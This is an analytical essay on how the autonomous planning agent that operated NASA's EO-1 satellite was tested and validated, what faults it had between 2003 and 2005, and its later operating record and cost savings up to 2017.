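The team probably never flew a separate shadow stage. Neither NASA JPL's log nor the account by Rabideau and colleagues includes one. The 2003 plan listed a switch from shadow to active mode among the bridge's functions, but Tran and colleagues left it out of their otherwise similar list in 2005. The nearest equivalent came in the hours before each flight test, when EO-1 took images from ground-made sequences. The planner and executive usually sat idle in the background during those hours, so the planner produced no commands to inspect.

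The team let the agent send real commands in small steps instead of blocking them. In October 2003 the tests started with goals that expanded into only a few commands, then moved on to a calibration and finally to a complete imaging sequence, from setting the reaction wheels to erasing the recorder. That sequence took several hours, far longer than a ground contact, so operators could watch only part of it. Rabideau and colleagues wrote that the team began by monitoring the critical section that collected the data, and later ran the whole sequence "in the blind". After each test, the team reset the recorder's processor, which restarted the original software.

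This approach provided evidence that could not have come from shadow operation, which blocks the agent's commands, so their effects can't be observed. For example, the team did not see that the instruments responded late to commands until the agent operated them. But the team gave up the chance to compare many of the agent's sequences with the ground team's before any of the agent's could affect the satellite.

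### The 20 validation experiments

The team had signed an agreement with the NASA project that funded it, setting out what would count as success. The agent had to demonstrate four capabilities, five times each:

- send image data to Earth
- take an image of a requested target
- keep or discard image data according to its content
- choose and take another image because of what it had found in an earlier one, at least once within 48 hours

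Five flights between 8 and 29 January 2004 each included an image and a downlink, which together made up half of the 20 successes. The first retargeting was on 17 March, when the agent took an image of the Great Sand Dunes, ran the cloud check and then imaged Port-au-Prince. On 7 May it detected heat from Mount Erebus, an Antarctic volcano, and according to NASA it ordered another image, which EO-1 took several hours later. The team completed the set on 14 May.

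The agreement set no limit on failures, and the team repeated attempts that failed. The log records five successful retargetings in eight attempts. The attempt on 25 March failed because of complete cloud cover, and the one on 1 April because of a time-out. On 7 April the recorder's processor reset after operators sent a routine command to clear some counters. The original programmers had not expected that processor to send so many commands, and a memory buffer overflowed. The agent was out of service for several days.

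The experiments therefore showed that the agent could do these things, but not how reliably. If its chance of success was the same in every attempt, five successes in eight are compatible with a chance of about 25% to 90%. The last four attempts all succeeded, which suggests that the repairs helped.

NASA JPL also recorded the results inconsistently. Its summary table lists 25 March as a successful retargeting, but its log marks that attempt as unsuccessful. The log includes a success on 14 May that the table omits, so both total five. The discrepancy doesn't affect the completion date, because the fifth test of keeping or discarding data also took place on 14 May.

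When the agent analysed images for cloud, the tests covered its decision to delete an image but not the deletion itself. The team needed the image on the ground to check the agent's judgement, so it scheduled a dummy activity in place of the real deletion. The five deletions that counted towards validation used the heat-detection program instead of the cloud check, and NASA JPL did not state whether those were also simulated.

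### The fault record to July 2005

By July 2005, NASA JPL had counted about 25 anomalies, four of which caused the loss of scenes. EO-1 had taken more than 3,000 images under the agent's control by then, or roughly 120 for every anomaly. NASA JPL pointed out that the team had not originally built or tested the software to run the satellite full time.

Anomalies were generally more frequent after a new software release. New code usually brings new faults, and the team had also changed how it tested. Chien and colleagues explained in 2005 that exhaustive testing of later versions had taken months "for little payoff", so they tested mainly what had changed. This took less effort but was less likely to catch faults that a change caused elsewhere. For example, in February 2005 a new feature, the summary program, overwrote the planner's memory. In May 2005, newly released ground software deleted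 a file of goals while the planner was reading it. The planner crashed, and the agent missed two ground contacts before operators stepped in.

Correcting a release was also slow. A full upload took three weeks, followed by days of checks, and the team released only four versions in about 18 months. Between releases, it had to patch the software in orbit or ask operators to work around a fault.

### An overloaded processor in November 2003

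On 19 November 2003, the agent was taking its first image when the recorder's processor reset. The processor's original software included a memory scrub, a routine that cycles through memory to correct errors. Its programmers had marked the scrub as critical, so the processor would reset if the scrub did not run for eight seconds. One of the agent's tasks had a higher priority than the scrub. The processor had been only 80% busy at the end of a recording on the testbed, but it reached 100% in flight, leaving no time for the scrub.

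The software restarted while the recorder was still in recording mode. This triggered a monitor on the main processor, which switched off the recorder and erased the agent's code and logs. EO-1 was out of contact at the time, so the team had no live data either. They could not reproduce the fault on the testbed.

The JPL and Goddard teams agreed on a list of checks. According to Chien and colleagues, if the checks found nothing within three weeks, the teams would resume the flight tests anyway. In the next test, the spacecraft would photograph a ground station, so that operators could watch live if the fault returned. The teams found the cause after two and a half weeks. NASA JPL wrote that engineers then removed the scrub's critical status, while Chien and colleagues wrote that the software would now log an error instead of switching off the recorder.

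Shadow operation might have revealed this fault sooner, but the fault could still have caused a reset. The agent caused the reset by using processor time, and the software bridge could block only the agent's commands.

### A false failure in April 2004

On 1 April 2004, EO-1 photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, and the agent copied the wavelength bands it needed from the recorder into memory. It had scheduled an immediate analysis of the copied data to identify snow, water, ice and land, and another an hour later to look for cloud.

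The copying succeeded, but a bug in the flight software's time code made the executive's confirmation check time out. The executive treated the copying as failed and left the relevant record in its database unchanged. The planner monitored that record and therefore treated both analyses as lacking their data. It had already locked the snow and ice analysis and handed it to the executive, so the planner could not withdraw it. The executive checked the same record before starting that analysis and blocked it. The planner still controlled the cloud analysis, so it deleted that analysis from the schedule.

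This showed that the executive could stop an activity that the planner had released too early. Tran and colleagues wrote that it showed how the layered design "ensured the safety of the agent", but there was no hazard, and the data that the analyses needed were in fact available. Both programs also relied on the same database record, so one wrong entry caused errors in both.

Tran and colleagues suggested checking several records before treating a command as failed. A similar false alarm occurred on 26 February 2005, when the Advanced Land Imager's cover closed but the processor was too busy for the executive to register it. The executive resent the command, which did no harm, and the team again recommended taking a second reading.

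### Two faults from overlapping scenes

On 21 February 2005, operators saw that EO-1 was not sending down any of the expected images. They stopped the agent and replayed data from the planner. While resolving a conflict between two overlapping scenes, the planner had put the spacecraft into an abnormal state that it could not correct automatically. Every later scene conflicted with that state, so the planner kept deleting them, and EO-1 lost 11 scenes.

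The satellite was not harmed, so the agent remained safe by the team's definition, but it was useless until people intervened because deleting scenes did not correct the abnormal state. The team patched the scheduling algorithm. It considered adding a program to recognise a long-lasting abnormal state and prompt the planner to correct it, but rejected this because it would have required large changes.

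Four months later, on 19 June, two overlapping scenes caused another problem despite the patch. The planner released the activity to open the instrument covers but not the matching one to close them. The open covers conflicted with later scenes, so the planner began to delete those scenes. But it did not delete the turn back towards Earth that went with each scene, and it passed one of these turns to the executive.

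The executive's script found the covers open and, because its rules barred turning the spacecraft in that state, closed them before the turn. That restored the normal state, so the planner could schedule scenes again.

Of the faults the team described, this one gives the best evidence for layered checks. The covers really were open, and the executive corrected the planner's mistake. The recovery was partly luck, though, because the executive closed the covers only when a leftover turn required it. NASA JPL reported a second patch to the scheduling algorithm but did not explain why the first had not been enough.

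NASA JPL classified both faults as modelling errors, although the team fixed both by changing the planner's code. This casts some doubt on NASA JPL's statement that modelling errors were the most common type. Of the 14 anomalies it described in detail, it classified six as software errors, five as modelling errors, three as operator errors and none as hardware faults. Modelling errors may still have been the most common overall, but only if they made up a larger share of the 11 or so anomalies it did not describe.

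### Operator errors

All three operator errors happened between 15 November and 6 December 2004, soon after operators began using the agent for everyday work. In one, mismatched memory addresses caused the planner to load random data instead of the day's goals, and it went back to its existing plan. In another, a late upload led to a lost scene because the planner ignored any goal due to start within 40 minutes. In the third, planners on the ground gave two scenes the same file number, so the recorder could not store the second. The team prevented repeats by automating steps and adding checks on the ground.

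Even a correct action by an operator could lead the agent to change its plan wrongly. On 31 January 2005, operators switched on the transceiver for an unscheduled contact. The planner's model allowed the transceiver to be switched on only from "off", so the planner found a conflict with the next scheduled contact and deleted that contact. The operators switched the transceiver off, but too late for the planner to restore the contact safely. Losing a contact was potentially more serious than losing an image, because operators needed contacts to intervene. The team removed the rule from the model.

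### Routine operation and later record

NASA JPL gives two dates for the agent becoming EO-1's primary operations system, November 2004 and January 2005. It also dates continuous use from January, so the agent may have taken over in November and begun running around the clock in January. Even then there were interruptions, since Chien and colleagues put the longest unbroken run at three weeks as of April 2005.

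By that time the operators trusted the agent more than some of its developers did. When the software crashed in early 2005, the operations team proposed restarting it after two weeks even if nobody had found the cause. Chien and colleagues wrote that some developers had become strongly averse to risk, and that the operators were often more willing to push the software.

The agent also made the satellite cheaper to run. NASA later wrote that taking an image had required 67 steps by flight engineers, which the software replaced with a single command. According to NASA JPL, EO-1's annual operating cost fell from $3.6 million in the 2005 financial year to $1.6 million in 2006, and the mission manager estimated that the agent accounted for about $1 million of the reduction. Sherwood and colleagues reported a fall from $2.5 million to $1 million, but credited both the agent and an automated ground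 system.

NASA JPL also projected total savings of $113 million over five years, but $108 million of that was an estimate of added image value rather than a cut in spending. The estimate assumed that the agent made EO-1's images worth ten times what customers had been paying.

The agent ran EO-1 until the mission ended. JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, a later summary by the team, credits it with more than 67,000 images and about 3 million commands between 2004 and 2017. The planning software controlled everything except manoeuvres to adjust the orbit. The summary does not include a count of faults, so it does not show whether they became rarer after 2005.

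It reports that a better thermal model in the ground planner let EO-1 take 33% more scenes. The earlier model had presumably been too conservative about heat. That kind of error causes no anomaly, so it would not have appeared in the fault record, even though it may have lost EO-1 far more images than the faults did. NASA switched the satellite off on 30 March 2017 because it had run out of fuel.
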